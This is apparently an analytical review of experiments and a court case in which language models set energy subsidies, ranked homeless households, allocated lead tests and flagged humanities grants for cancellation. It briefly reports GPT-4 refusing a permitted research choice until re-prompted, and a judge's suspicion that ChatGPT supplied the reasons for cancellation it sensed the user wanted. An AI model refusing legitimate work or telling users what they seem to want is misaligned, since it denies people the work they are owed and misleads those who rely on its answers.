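| Daily cost, model against no policy | €27.7 | €24.9 to €30.4 | Yes |
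| Gini, model against fixed rule | 0.025 | −0.003 to 0.052 | No |
| Daily cost, model against fixed rule | €15.4 | €9.3 to €21.4 | Yes |

So the model beat doing nothing on both measures, but with only five populations, its lead over the rule on inequality could be chance. The Wilcoxon test, one of those used, ranks the five differences by size. If the model does better in all five populations, the p-value is 1/2⁵ = 0.03, the lowest possible with five. Against the rule it was 0.06, or 2/32, which implies that the rule did better in one population, but by less than it lost in any of the others. Jadhav and More call this result "directional" in the body of the paper, but their summary says the model outperformed the rule on equity.

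Making the households realistic may not have mattered much. When Jadhav and More gave them random attributes instead of Hungarian ones, the subsidies matched the burdens slightly less well (a score of 0.70 instead of 0.79), but this difference wasn't significant either. They compared the simulated energy use with meter readings from a single home in France between 2006 and 2010. They regard this as a rough check that the daily pattern is plausible.

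### Six models, from 235 billion parameters to 0.8 billion

For the comparison by size, Jadhav and More kept the households the same and changed only the model that set the levers. They express each result as "equity retained", the share of the largest model's reduction in the Gini coefficient that another model achieves:

equity retained = (0.351 − Gini with this model) / (0.351 − Gini with the largest model).

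The largest model reduced the coefficient by 0.049, to 0.302. The smallest reduced it by 0.045, to 0.306, which is 92% of the largest model's reduction (0.045/0.049). The last row applies the same formula to the fixed rule, a calculation Jadhav and More don't make.

| Policy set by | Active parameters (billions) | Gini | Equity retained (%) | Energy per decision (Wh) | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
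| Qwen3 235B | 22 | 0.302 | 100 | 0.275 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3 | 0.305 | 95 | 0.029 | not given |
| Qwen3.6 27B (reasoning) | 27 | 0.336 | 31 | 1.107 | 18 of 20 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7 | 0.306 | 92 | 0.078 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 | 0.310 | 85 | 0.026 | 1 of 20 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | 0.306 | 92 | 0.011 | 0 of 20 |
| Fixed rule | – | 0.330 | 43 | – | – |

(Some percentages differ by a point or so from what the rounded coefficients give.)

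By these figures, a model that runs on a laptop does nearly as well as one with almost 300 times as many parameters, while using about a twenty-fourth of the energy. A small town or charity might also value being able to run the model on its own computer, without paying a cloud provider or sending its data elsewhere.

A change of 0.001 in the Gini coefficient moves equity retained by two percentage points, and each model's results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.02 to 0.03, so the gap between 92% and 95% is not meaningful. Jadhav and More correctly conclude that the largest model and the four smaller ones that answered reliably are statistically indistinguishable, but this does not show that they are equally good. In the comparison with the fixed rule, the 95% interval extended about 0.027 either way, more than half of the largest model's gain. If comparisons between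 two models were as noisy, five seeds could miss a large difference. Those comparisons may well be less noisy, because the models seem to have chosen similar subsidies, but Jadhav and More report no paired tests between models.

The energy figures are estimates too. Jadhav and More multiplied the number of tokens each model wrote by its number of active parameters and a constant from earlier research, rather than measuring power use. The constant doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every model, but the ranking does depend on the assumption that energy rises in proportion to active parameters.

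### Was the 27-billion model bad at policy?

The reasoning model did worse than the fixed rule, even though it had the most active parameters and used four times as much energy as the largest model.

The simulated day has four policy periods, so five seeds give 20 decisions per model. The 27-billion-parameter model reached its token limit in all 20, and 18 were replaced by the fallback, a preset choice of price limits and subsidy. The other two were usable but may have been draft numbers taken from the model's working, which the program that reads the answers searches when the answer is empty.

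The model made so few decisions itself that it could hardly affect its score. Assume, as a rough approximation, that each decision contributes equally to the result. The fallback must then have scored about 34% if the model's own decisions were worth nothing, or about 23% if they were as good as the largest model's. With the same fallback, improving the model's decisions from worthless to that level would have raised the total score by only ten points.

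Jadhav and More accept that the 31% reflects the fallback rather than poor reasoning about policy. They present it as a finding about deployment: "reasoning-heavy LLMs are the wrong tool for cheap, high-cadence policy decisions". An official choosing a system does need to know that a model may return nothing. To the objection that the token budget was too small, they reply that more tokens use more energy, so even if a larger budget let this model match the best one, it would still need far more energy than the small models for the same benefit.

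The reasoning model's token budget was almost certainly much smaller than the 32,768 tokens that Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the model, recommends for most queries. The energy estimates allow a rough check. Dividing each model's estimate by its active parameters gives a number proportional to the tokens it wrote, which is 1.107/27 = 0.041 for the reasoning model and 0.2745/22 = 0.0125 for the largest model. The reasoning model therefore wrote about 3.3 times as much, and because it always hit the limit, the budget must have been about 3.3 times the length of the largest model's average answer. With a budget of 32,768 tokens, the largest model would have needed almost 10,000 tokens on average to return four numbers.

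The team's model card also explains how to turn the reasoning off so the model answers directly. Qwen's documentation page *Thinking* and Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* both describe a separate cap on the reasoning, after which the model has to stop and answer. These options undermine Jadhav and More's claim that the failure is "intrinsic" to using a reasoning model for a short structured answer. With its reasoning off and answers as long as the largest model's, the 27-billion-parameter model would have used about 0.2745 × 27/22 = 0.34 Wh per decision. That is about 30 times as much as the smallest model used, so the energy argument for small models would still hold.

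The energy argument is weaker than it seems, however. The reasoning model's 1.1 Wh would power a 10-watt lamp for under seven minutes, and the community needs only four decisions a day. If longer reasoning led to a noticeably better subsidy, even several watt-hours would be worth using. It is unknown whether it would, because the experiment cut off the model's reasoning before it finished.

Other evidence suggests that the reasoning budget can make a large difference. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested another Qwen model in a cooperative game about a simulated bomb. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of games with reasoning off, 30.6% with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with no reasoning, capped reasoning mostly helped more teams act in time, while wrong actions rose slightly from 97 to 109. If subsidies worked the same way, a model that had to stop early would give usable answers,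 but not the best it could produce. However, a subsidy with four numbers may be too simple for longer reasoning to help as much.

Removing the cap does not always help. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that two 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning models sometimes never stopped reasoning, and scored near zero on its tests when run without a cap. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. So the risk Jadhav and More identified is real, but settings can reduce it.

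The 27-billion-parameter model probably could have chosen a reasonable subsidy. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports a score of 87.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, which is competitive with models several times its size. This doesn't prove that the model would have set a good subsidy, but it makes a lack of intelligence an unlikely reason for the result.

The models also differed in more than size. According to Qwen, the 235-billion and 30-billion models are versions that answer directly, and the 0.8-billion model does so by default. The 27-billion model reasons by default. If Jadhav and More kept these defaults, it was the only one of the four Qwen models that wrote out long reasoning. Its low score therefore can't show that larger models do worse, or that reasoning leads to worse policy.

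### One number decides almost everything

Jadhav and More compared the final Gini coefficient with the subsidy weight across eight policy conditions. A straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.985, meaning that the subsidy weight alone accounts for 98.5% of the variation in inequality between the conditions. The price ceiling, price floor and carbon allowance can have added very little to what the subsidy already explained.

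The town council's three households show how this happens. Their energy burdens are 20%, 12% and 5%, and only the first has a below-median income. Suppose the only policy available is a percentage discount on the first household's bill.

| Discount (%) | Burdens (%) | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 / 12 / 5 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 16 / 12 / 5 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 12 / 12 / 5 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 8 / 12 / 5 | 0.19 |

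The discount determines the outcome, so two models that pick similar discounts will get similar scores, however different they are otherwise. A model could do well here by picking anything near 40%, whether it had thought carefully about poverty or had simply learned that such subsidies are often generous. The choice isn't trivial, though, since a 60% discount overshoots.

If one number drives the outcome, the fixed rule may have done worse, at 43%, mainly because its formula set the subsidy too low. Jadhav and More argue that the comparison with the rule isolates the value of reasoning, but it may mostly reflect the size of the subsidy. Multiplying the rule's subsidy by a constant might close most of the gap. The adjusted rule would take less compute than even the 0.8-billion model, and anyone could read it.

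The subsidy also has no funding source, so the instruction not to raise the net cost of the grid doesn't limit it. If the daily cost in the results is what households pay after the discount, part of the €27.7 saving is the unfunded subsidy itself. The same would apply to the estimated social return, which counts savings on bills as a benefit and was 101.1 for the model and 45.0 for the rule.

Jadhav and More write that their model comparison should count as a test of whether a model returns "a well-calibrated policy scalar", meaning a single sensible number, and not as evidence about a subsidy that someone has to fund. They call a new comparison with a funded subsidy the most important next step.

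### A harder test for small models

On that narrower task, the small models did well. The 0.8-billion-parameter model had to read a short statistical summary and return four numbers in a fixed format. Small models often struggle with formats, but this one gave a usable answer all 20 times. A council that has already chosen its measure, its levers and a safe range for each could reasonably try a small model before paying for a large one. It should also try a rule, or just fixed values.

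A funded subsidy would require more judgment. Suppose the council gives the first household the 40% discount, which costs €40, and recovers the money by adding €13.33 to every bill. The first household's burden then falls from 20% to 14.7% instead of 12%. The second household, which isn't rich at €1,000 a month, pays more to help a poorer one, and its burden rises from 12% to 13.3%. The third's rises from 5% to 5.4%. Inequality still falls, with the Gini coefficient going from 0.27 to 0.18. If the council charges the whole €40 to the richest household instead, the burdens are 12%, 12% and 6.3%, and the Gini coefficient is 0.12.

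The second arrangement better serves the goal of reducing inequality, but both break the rule "do not raise anyone else's bill". A model that set the levy as well as the discount would have to identify this conflict and either weigh the households' interests or check with the council what it wanted. EqGrid gave the smallest and largest models no reason to do this, and they could easily differ on it.

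## How do models perform on real cases of need and public funding?

EqGrid uses simulated households, but three American cases involved real people, places or projects. In two of them, researchers had models rank homeless households in St. Louis and allocate lead tests in three cities. These were experiments and did not decide who got housing or tests. In the third, government staff used ChatGPT in 2025 to help choose which humanities grants to cancel, and those grants ended.

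### Ten pairs of homeless households

St. Louis doesn't have enough supported housing for everyone who asks for it. Households answer a questionnaire, and a points system turns their answers into a vulnerability score. The policy is to help the most vulnerable first, although caseworkers also use their own judgment.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested whether language models make similar choices. They began with ten pairs of household profiles from an earlier experiment, which drew on the city's records and recruited 458 online workers. In each pair, one household gets transitional housing, which is long-term and includes support, and the other gets an emergency shelter bed.

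A person could reasonably give the housing to either household. A "vulnerability-oriented" choice gives it to the household more likely to become homeless again, because that household needs more help. An "outcome-oriented" choice gives it to the other household, because housing may solve its problem for good. The outcome score is the percentage of choices that are outcome-oriented.

Eight models took the test. Two had 70 billion parameters (Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama) and one had 27 billion (Gemma 3). The others were two versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Gemini 2.0, whose developers don't publish their sizes. All are now old. Each model judged every pair ten times under each of four conditions:

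- It saw only the household's details, such as its size, income and disabilities.
- It saw only a prediction of the household's risk (low, medium or high) of returning to homelessness within two years under each type of help.
- It saw both.
- It saw the details and had to make its own prediction before choosing.

When given only the details of each household, the models tended to mix the two approaches. A model might favour the riskier household in one pair and the safer one in the next, as the human participants had. These choices weren't random, since a model usually gave the same answer each time it was shown a given pair.

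When shown only the predictions, each model settled on one approach, as most people had. Seven models favoured the safer household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always favoured the riskier one, with an outcome score of 6. When shown both the details and the predictions, every model except the DeepSeek model moved towards the approach it had taken with predictions alone. Making their own predictions first had little effect on the models, although a similar exercise had moved about a third of people towards outcomes.

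When given clear information about risk, seven of the eight models did the opposite of what St. Louis's policy requires. The prompt did not include the policy's rule that the most vulnerable come first. It described providers as deciding "based on household need and available resources", followed by the question of which household to prioritise, so the meaning of "prioritise" was left to each model. GPT-4 initially refused to choose, on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, and the researchers repeated the prompt until it did.

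### From pairs to a full ranking

A housing service needs to rank its whole waiting list, so Pokharel and colleagues had models use questionnaires to rank 1,584 households that the city had assessed between 2021 and 2024. Because the data were confidential, the researchers had to run the models on their own computers. This limited them to two small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion.

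Models are unreliable at ordering long lists in one go, so the researchers built each ranking from pairs:

1. Draw about 40% of all possible pairs of households. For the 325 single adults, that is about 21,000 pairs.
2. Ask the model which household in each pair should get the housing.
3. Imagine someone who walks from household to household, moving each time from a loser to one of the households that beat it.
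4. Rank the households by how much time the walker spends at each in the long run.

The researchers did this twice with each model and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also compared the rankings with the VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire score that St. Louis and over a thousand other North American communities have used.

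| Group | Llama, run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 with run 2 | Llama with VI-SPDAT (both runs) | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT (both runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

The same model thus produced two very different waiting lists from the same questionnaires. A family near the top of one could easily be in the middle of the other. The researchers also checked which answers best predicted a household's rank, and these changed between runs. Among families, living in a car predicted a higher rank in one of Llama's runs and a lower rank in the other.

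The rankings also had little to do with a different official measure, a score for medical frailty, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.16.

Some of the disagreement with the official scores comes from the instability, because repeated rankings that barely match each other can't all closely match the same scores. But noise alone would scatter the correlations around zero, and all six of Llama's correlations with the VI-SPDAT are negative. Llama may have favored households that seemed likely to do well, as most of the larger models did in the pairs. The ranking prompt again left out the rule that the most vulnerable come first, so the comparison partly tests whether the models followed the city's policy without being given it.

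### Why the pairs looked better than the rankings

Models resembled ordinary people in their choices on the ten pairs but failed to produce a stable ranking from pairs, partly because the tests used different models. The two models used for the ranking were much smaller than the eight tested on the ten pairs. The ranking task was also harder, because it used questionnaires with 35 to 54 questions instead of short profiles, and many households on a real list are hard to tell apart.

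The models also resembled people only loosely. An outcome score averages ten pairs, so two judges who both score 50 may have made opposite choices in every pair. When given only the details, the models resembled people mainly in being inconsistent from one pair to the next. That doesn't matter in a comparison with people, but someone who switches principles from pair to pair will struggle to rank 698 families.

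Small preferences also get lost in a long list. In one run, each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons. If the model had tossed a coin every time, luck alone would have made the households' shares of wins vary by about 4.4 percentage points (the standard deviation). Suppose the model's actual preferences add a variation of 2.5 points. The expected correlation between two runs is then

2.5² / (2.5² + 4.4²) = 0.24,

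which is about what Llama achieved. (The calculation ranks households by their share of wins, which is simpler than the researchers' method.) On this estimate, the questionnaires hardly affected who won. A model that usually picks whichever household comes first in the prompt would produce the same pattern.

The ranking method may itself have added noise, since each run apparently used a new sample of pairs. The researchers could have checked this by using the official score to pick the winner of each pair and seeing whether two runs produced matching rankings, but they report no such test.

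### The official scores are a poor yardstick too

A model that disagrees with the VI-SPDAT isn't necessarily wrong. Critics say the score is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the score at least came from a political process in which a community decided whom to help.

They also compared all the rankings with which households later received intensive housing help. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen household that received help ranked above a randomly chosen one that didn't. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

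| Group | VI-SPDAT | Frailty score | Llama (both runs) | DeepSeek (both runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| Families | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| Young people | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.51 |

For families and young people, almost nothing predicted who got help. Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT did best, but with only 68 recipients, its 95% confidence interval overlaps Llama's, so the lead could be due to chance. Llama's ranking of single adults also predicted who got help, even though it was slightly negatively correlated with the VI-SPDAT's. Its ranking may reflect something that caseworkers notice but the VI-SPDAT doesn't measure.

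Caseworkers' decisions are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on which homes are free that week. In earlier research, three of the same authors found that caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that would gain more from intensive help, although the official policy discourages choosing households by expected outcome.

The study therefore has no correct ranking to measure the models against. The instability is still evidence against the two small models, because two lists as different as Llama's can't both be close to the right order, whatever it is. The study doesn't show whether a larger model would be as unstable, because no larger model did the ranking.

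### Lead tests in three cities

Lead damages children's developing nervous systems, and many children in older city housing never get a blood test. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked models to distribute 1,000 test kits within each of three cities: Chicago, New York and Washington, D.C.

To judge the answers, the researchers first built their own Priority Score for 136 neighbourhoods:

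score = 0.5 × P + β × U + γ × H.

P is the prevalence of raised lead levels (cases per 1,000 tests), U is the percentage of children not tested, and H is the share of residents with public health insurance, which in the United States mostly covers poorer and older people. The researchers included insurance because it correlated with prevalence (0.41 to 0.63, depending on the city). Renting and peeling paint correlated about as strongly (0.62 and 0.59), and old paint is itself a source of lead.

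The weights for untested children (β) and insurance (γ) depend on r, the correlation between insurance and prevalence. The paper defines γ as half of r in the text but as r in the printed algorithm. In both, β = 0.5 × (1 − γ). If r is 0.6, the text gives β = 0.35 and γ = 0.3. The algorithm gives β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6, so insurance counts for more than lead in that version.

This can change the ranking. In an invented example, neighbourhood A scores 8, 8 and 3 out of 10 on P, U and H, and neighbourhood B scores 6, 5 and 9. A leads by 7.7 to 7.45 with the weights in the text, but B leads by 9.4 to 7.4 with those in the algorithm.

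The models didn't receive this formula or any data. The prompt instructed them to do "deep research" and rank neighbourhoods by four factors: the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of raised lead levels per 1,000 tests, and the percentage of residents with public insurance. It gave no weights for these factors. The models had to find the figures themselves, in some modes by searching the web for up to half an hour.

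Afane and colleagues used the three neighbourhoods with the highest Priority Scores in each of the three cities as targets, and counted how many of these nine appeared in each model's top three for each city.

| Model and mode | Targets found (of 9) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, Deep Research | 6 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT 5, Agent Mode | 5 | 23.0 |
| Claude 4.5, Extended Thinking | 5 | 2.6 |
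| Claude 4.5, Deep Research | 3 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Deep Research | 2 | 3.1 |

Random choice would find roughly one of the nine, so most of the models clearly found something useful, but they also made serious mistakes. None put West Englewood, which has one of the two highest rates in Chicago, in its top three. In Washington, ZIP code 20011 has almost twice the prevalence of the next area, yet Gemini and Claude's Deep Research mode left it out of their top three. The finished reports looked detailed and well supported, but the researchers found that some cited old figures when the same source had newer ones, and some relied on articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without giving any numbers.

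Gemini's allocation for Washington suggests another cause. Gemini gave 505 of the 1,000 kits to ZIP codes 20032 and 20019. Lead prevalence in both is below the city average, but more than 40% of their residents have public insurance. The prompt described insurance as "a strong indicator of community vulnerability", so Gemini may have given too much weight to a hint from the researchers.

The accuracy figures also give no credit for near misses, so a model that names the fourth-highest area scores no better than one that names the safest area in the city. For example, ChatGPT's Agent Mode put South Lawndale first in Chicago. The researchers count this as an error, although their own score highlights South Lawndale as a critical neighbourhood. The paper gives only one allocation per model and city, so it can't show whether these models would have been more stable than the two in St. Louis.

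A health department might not want to use the Priority Score. To find as many poisoned children as possible with 1,000 kits, it should send them where each test is most likely to find a case. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 tests find a case in one neighbourhood and 10 in another, and that untested children have the same rates as tested ones. Then 100 kits would find about three cases in the first and one in the second, however many residents have public insurance. Adding insurance to the score serves the different goal of reaching families who may find it harder to get care. Both are reasonable meanings of "priority", and neither the prompt nor the score shows which one the city wants.

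### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US government agency that funds research, museums and archives. Its 2025 grant cuts served a policy of removing equity programmes. In January the president ordered agencies to end grants related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. At the start of April the NEH ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

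The fullest account is federal judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* from May 2026. NEH staff first rated each grant awarded since January 2021 for its connection to DEI and related topics. In March, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body in the president's office, took over. Neither had worked with grants before. One of them, Justin Fox, had already searched the project descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality".

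Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the NEH's own staff had marked as unrelated to it. He pasted in the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. Fox testified that he hadn't defined DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and his colleague never read the grant applications.

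ChatGPT's reasons went into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose what to cancel. Some of them were hard to connect with any meaning of DEI:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for a yes, in short |
|---|---|
| An edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares cultural heritage |
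| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | It improves students' well-being |

Two projects about veterans show what could change ChatGPT's answer. It answered no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, because the programme focused on veterans, but yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans.

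According to McMahon, the review as a whole identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI, and the government ended them for that reason alone. DOGE also cut other grants simply because they dated from the Biden administration, which brought the total to about 1,477. Only about 40 grants from those years survived.

The opinion doesn't give an error rate for ChatGPT. McMahon chose examples that illustrate the legal argument, and nobody checked a random sample of the answers.

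### Where the translation failed

In the NEH case, nobody defined DEI, and ChatGPT was asked whether each grant related to it "at all", which is true of almost any project about people. One flagged grant was for a whaling museum whose description promised an "inclusive" exhibition. ChatGPT's yes was a fair answer to the question, but the question was a bad test of whether a grant paid for a DEI programme. ChatGPT's yes to the Roman laws is harder to justify. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but the lack of a definition could also explain the answers.

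Whether an answer was wrong also depends on whose goal counts. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax massacre, the deadliest attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox testified that this was correct because the film focused on a single race. The NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, disagreed. If the goal was Fox's, the model applied it well. Congress set another goal in the law that created the NEH, directing the agency to support work on minority and tribal cultures and to pay particular regard to scholars from underrepresented groups.

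These failures are separate from the legal ones. McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful in three ways:

- They violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by punishing grant holders for viewpoints the government disliked and for their association with the previous administration.
- They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose grants.
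- DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants at all.

Even if ChatGPT had flagged only projects that really promoted DEI, the cancellations would still have been unlawful, because the government chose the projects for their viewpoint and DOGE had no power to cancel them. If Congress instead passed a valid rule against funding diversity training, and the NEH's own chair applied it with the same prompt, the edition of Roman laws would still lose its funding, even though neither Congress nor the chair would see a reason to cut it.

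The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". She noted that DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government also denied sorting grants by protected characteristics, and said the cancellations served legitimate aims such as rewarding merit and cutting waste. McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the projects' merit.

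ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported the ruling in early May. The ruling settled the legal position as of that month, but it came from a trial court, so a higher court could overturn it.

### Who could have caught the mistakes?

| | St. Louis rankings | Lead tests | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model was told | The two types of housing and both households' answers | Four factors, without weights or data | A short project description and the term "DEI" |
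| What it had to decide | Whether to favour need or likely success, and which answers matter | Which figures to trust, and how much each factor counts | What DEI means, and how slight a link is enough |
| Who could have caught the error | Anyone who ran the ranking twice | A health department with its own test records | NEH staff and the acting chair, if DOGE had listened |

Running the same St. Louis ranking again shows that something is wrong, without requiring agreement about who deserves housing. A charity could do this in an afternoon with a sample of old cases. By contrast, checking a model's answers to the homelessness policy dilemmas in the benchmark by Le Coz and colleagues means asking experts who often disagree.

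Casual readers would accept the lead allocations because the reports look thorough. They would need the actual figures for each neighbourhood to catch the mistakes. A department that has those figures and has chosen its weights can sort the neighbourhoods in a spreadsheet. The model is therefore most useful to agencies that lack the data, but without the data they can't easily check its allocations.

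The grants were the easiest to check because ChatGPT gave a reason for every answer, and many of the reasons were plainly absurd. Checking all 1,057 flagged grants at half a minute each would have taken about nine hours. McDonald read some of the reasons, although nobody had told him that they came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that the decision was DOGE's. DOGE rejected his advice.

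People who lost their grants couldn't see the reasons from the letter they received, which mentioned the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but not ChatGPT. The details emerged because scholarly associations and writers sued. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) credits depositions and records from the case with revealing what DOGE staff had done. The government first handed over only 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to complete the record. A family that dropped from 40th to 400th on a housing list would have much less chance of finding out why.

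## Do larger models and reasoning models translate goals better?

The two models that produced the unstable housing lists in St. Louis had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a larger model, or one that reasons at length, might do better. In Jadhav and More's simulated energy market, the smallest model reduced inequality almost as much as one nearly 300 times its size, but it only had to return four numbers. Other experiments give models more demanding tasks, and the results depend heavily on which ability they test.

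### Working out what residents want

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) had language models pick the winning projects from 24 sets of votes that earlier researchers had collected from online workers. Each set has about 75 voters, a budget of $400,000 or $500,000, and 10 or 20 projects, such as a dog park or security cameras for schools.

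The models received each set in three versions:

- a table of the projects each voter supported
- the same votes as sentences written by GPT-4o, which named the projects and added a remark such as that the voter cares about culture
- no votes, only each voter's age, sex and education.

The prompt instructed the model to divide each project's votes by its cost, then choose projects from the highest result down, skipping any that no longer fitted the budget. Damle and Faltings measured the chosen projects' value to voters as a share of what an ordinary program achieved. They also counted how often the answer was usable, meaning correctly formatted and within budget.

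These are the results for three models of the Qwen2.5 family, with the share of usable answers in brackets:

| Parameters (billions) | Votes in a table | Votes in sentences | No votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 (71%) | 0.54 (57%) | 0.63 (64%) |
| 14 | 0.63 (75%) | 0.59 (56%) | 0.58 (75%) |
| 72 | 0.59 (86%) | 0.66 (81%) | 0.57 (94%) |

When the votes were presented in a table, the smallest model chose slightly better projects than the largest. When they were presented in sentences, the largest did better, as the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell by 0.12 and the 72-billion-parameter model's rose by about 0.07. This pattern is consistent with size helping mainly with reading.

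Results from the other models make this less convincing. With votes written as sentences, Llama's 8-billion model scored 0.53 and its 70-billion model 0.46. Three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters averaged 0.53 with the table, 0.50 with sentences and 0.46 without votes. Damle and Faltings conclude that models in this range handle explicit votes competitively but struggle to infer what voters want. However, the drop from table to sentences is small, and the sentences weren't hard to interpret because they listed the project numbers. A comment such as "somewhere safe for the kids after school" would be much harder to interpret.

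Size helped more clearly with producing a usable answer. If an unusable answer is worth nothing and the scores above cover only usable ones, multiplying each score by the share of usable answers gives the value a city could expect. With sentences, this value rises from 0.30 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.33 and 0.53 for the larger ones. With the table, it rises from 0.46 to 0.47 and 0.51. The largest model has the highest expected value in all three versions, even where its choice of projects was the worst.

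The wording of the prompt mattered even more. Another prompt framed almost the same procedure as a knapsack problem, the textbook puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. This prompt raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on the table of votes from 0.59 to 0.90, a much larger difference than that between any two sizes of Qwen.

The original prompt may have scored low partly because its instructions didn't match the ordinary program used in the test. The prompt told the models to divide votes by cost, but the program ranked projects by votes alone in both published examples that give its order. One project with 51 votes and a cost of $250,000 came first in the program's order, but last of the five chosen projects when a model divided by cost. A model that followed the instruction exactly could therefore lose points. Other failures were real mistakes. Llama's 70-billion-parameter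 model once stopped after allocating $137,000 of a $500,000 budget, when the program had allocated $481,400.

Damle and Faltings also take the results without votes as a sign that models can infer people's wishes from their age, sex and education. The evidence is weak. They compared the projects that the 70- and 72-billion models predicted would be popular with those that were. The overlap was 0.31 to 0.47 for the top quarter of projects and 0.49 to 0.73 for the top three quarters. If the two lists are equally long, guessing would give 0.25 and 0.75, so the models predicted the favourites somewhat better than chance, but not these voters' wider preferences.

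### Working out whom a policy affects

Understanding a policy also means seeing who will gain and who will lose. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this for laws and programmes about AI. They gave a model a policy and information from before its adoption, then asked which of twelve broad groups, such as chip suppliers or model developers, the policy would affect, and whether each affected group would benefit or suffer. The score for finding the affected groups, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model names most of the right groups and few wrong ones.

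Le and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. Without training on the task, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.10. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.43 when the prompt also contained similar earlier policies, and slightly less without them. After the small model was trained on policies from before 2024, its score rose to 0.62, and it beat the large model by at least 0.17 at telling benefit from harm. Size therefore made a large difference between the untrained models, but training on the task was enough for the small model to overtake the large one.

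Some of that improvement may come from learning the patterns in how the test was labelled, because a program produced many of the labels in both the training data and the test. On a smaller test about named organisations, whose labels people had researched, training raised the score for benefit or harm only from 0.61 to 0.69.

Larger or newer models were not always better at this task either. In a version with 34 narrower groups, GPT-3.5, the oldest of three prompted models, was best at telling benefit from harm. All three models made worse predictions when a separate copy of the model played each group.

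### Agreeing with people about what is fair

To compare models with people, Han and colleagues asked 150 participants to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure and to judge ten divisions each. Each model then answered the same questions in the same order, giving about 1,500 answers per model.

The experiment had five treatments. Participants saw only their own share in one treatment and everybody's in the other four. In two of those four, they also learned how each of the other pirates valued his or her own share and the participant's. In three of the five treatments, the researchers asked participants whether their share was acceptable. In the remaining two, they asked whether participants would like to swap, and counted a refusal as a judgment that the share was fair.

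| Model | Parameters (billions) | Same answer as the person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 70 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not published | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | not published | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 55.1 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2.5 points either way, so Phi-4 did agree with these people more often than GPT-5.6-Terra or DeepSeek-R1 did. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model came second to last, so small size doesn't explain Phi-4's result.

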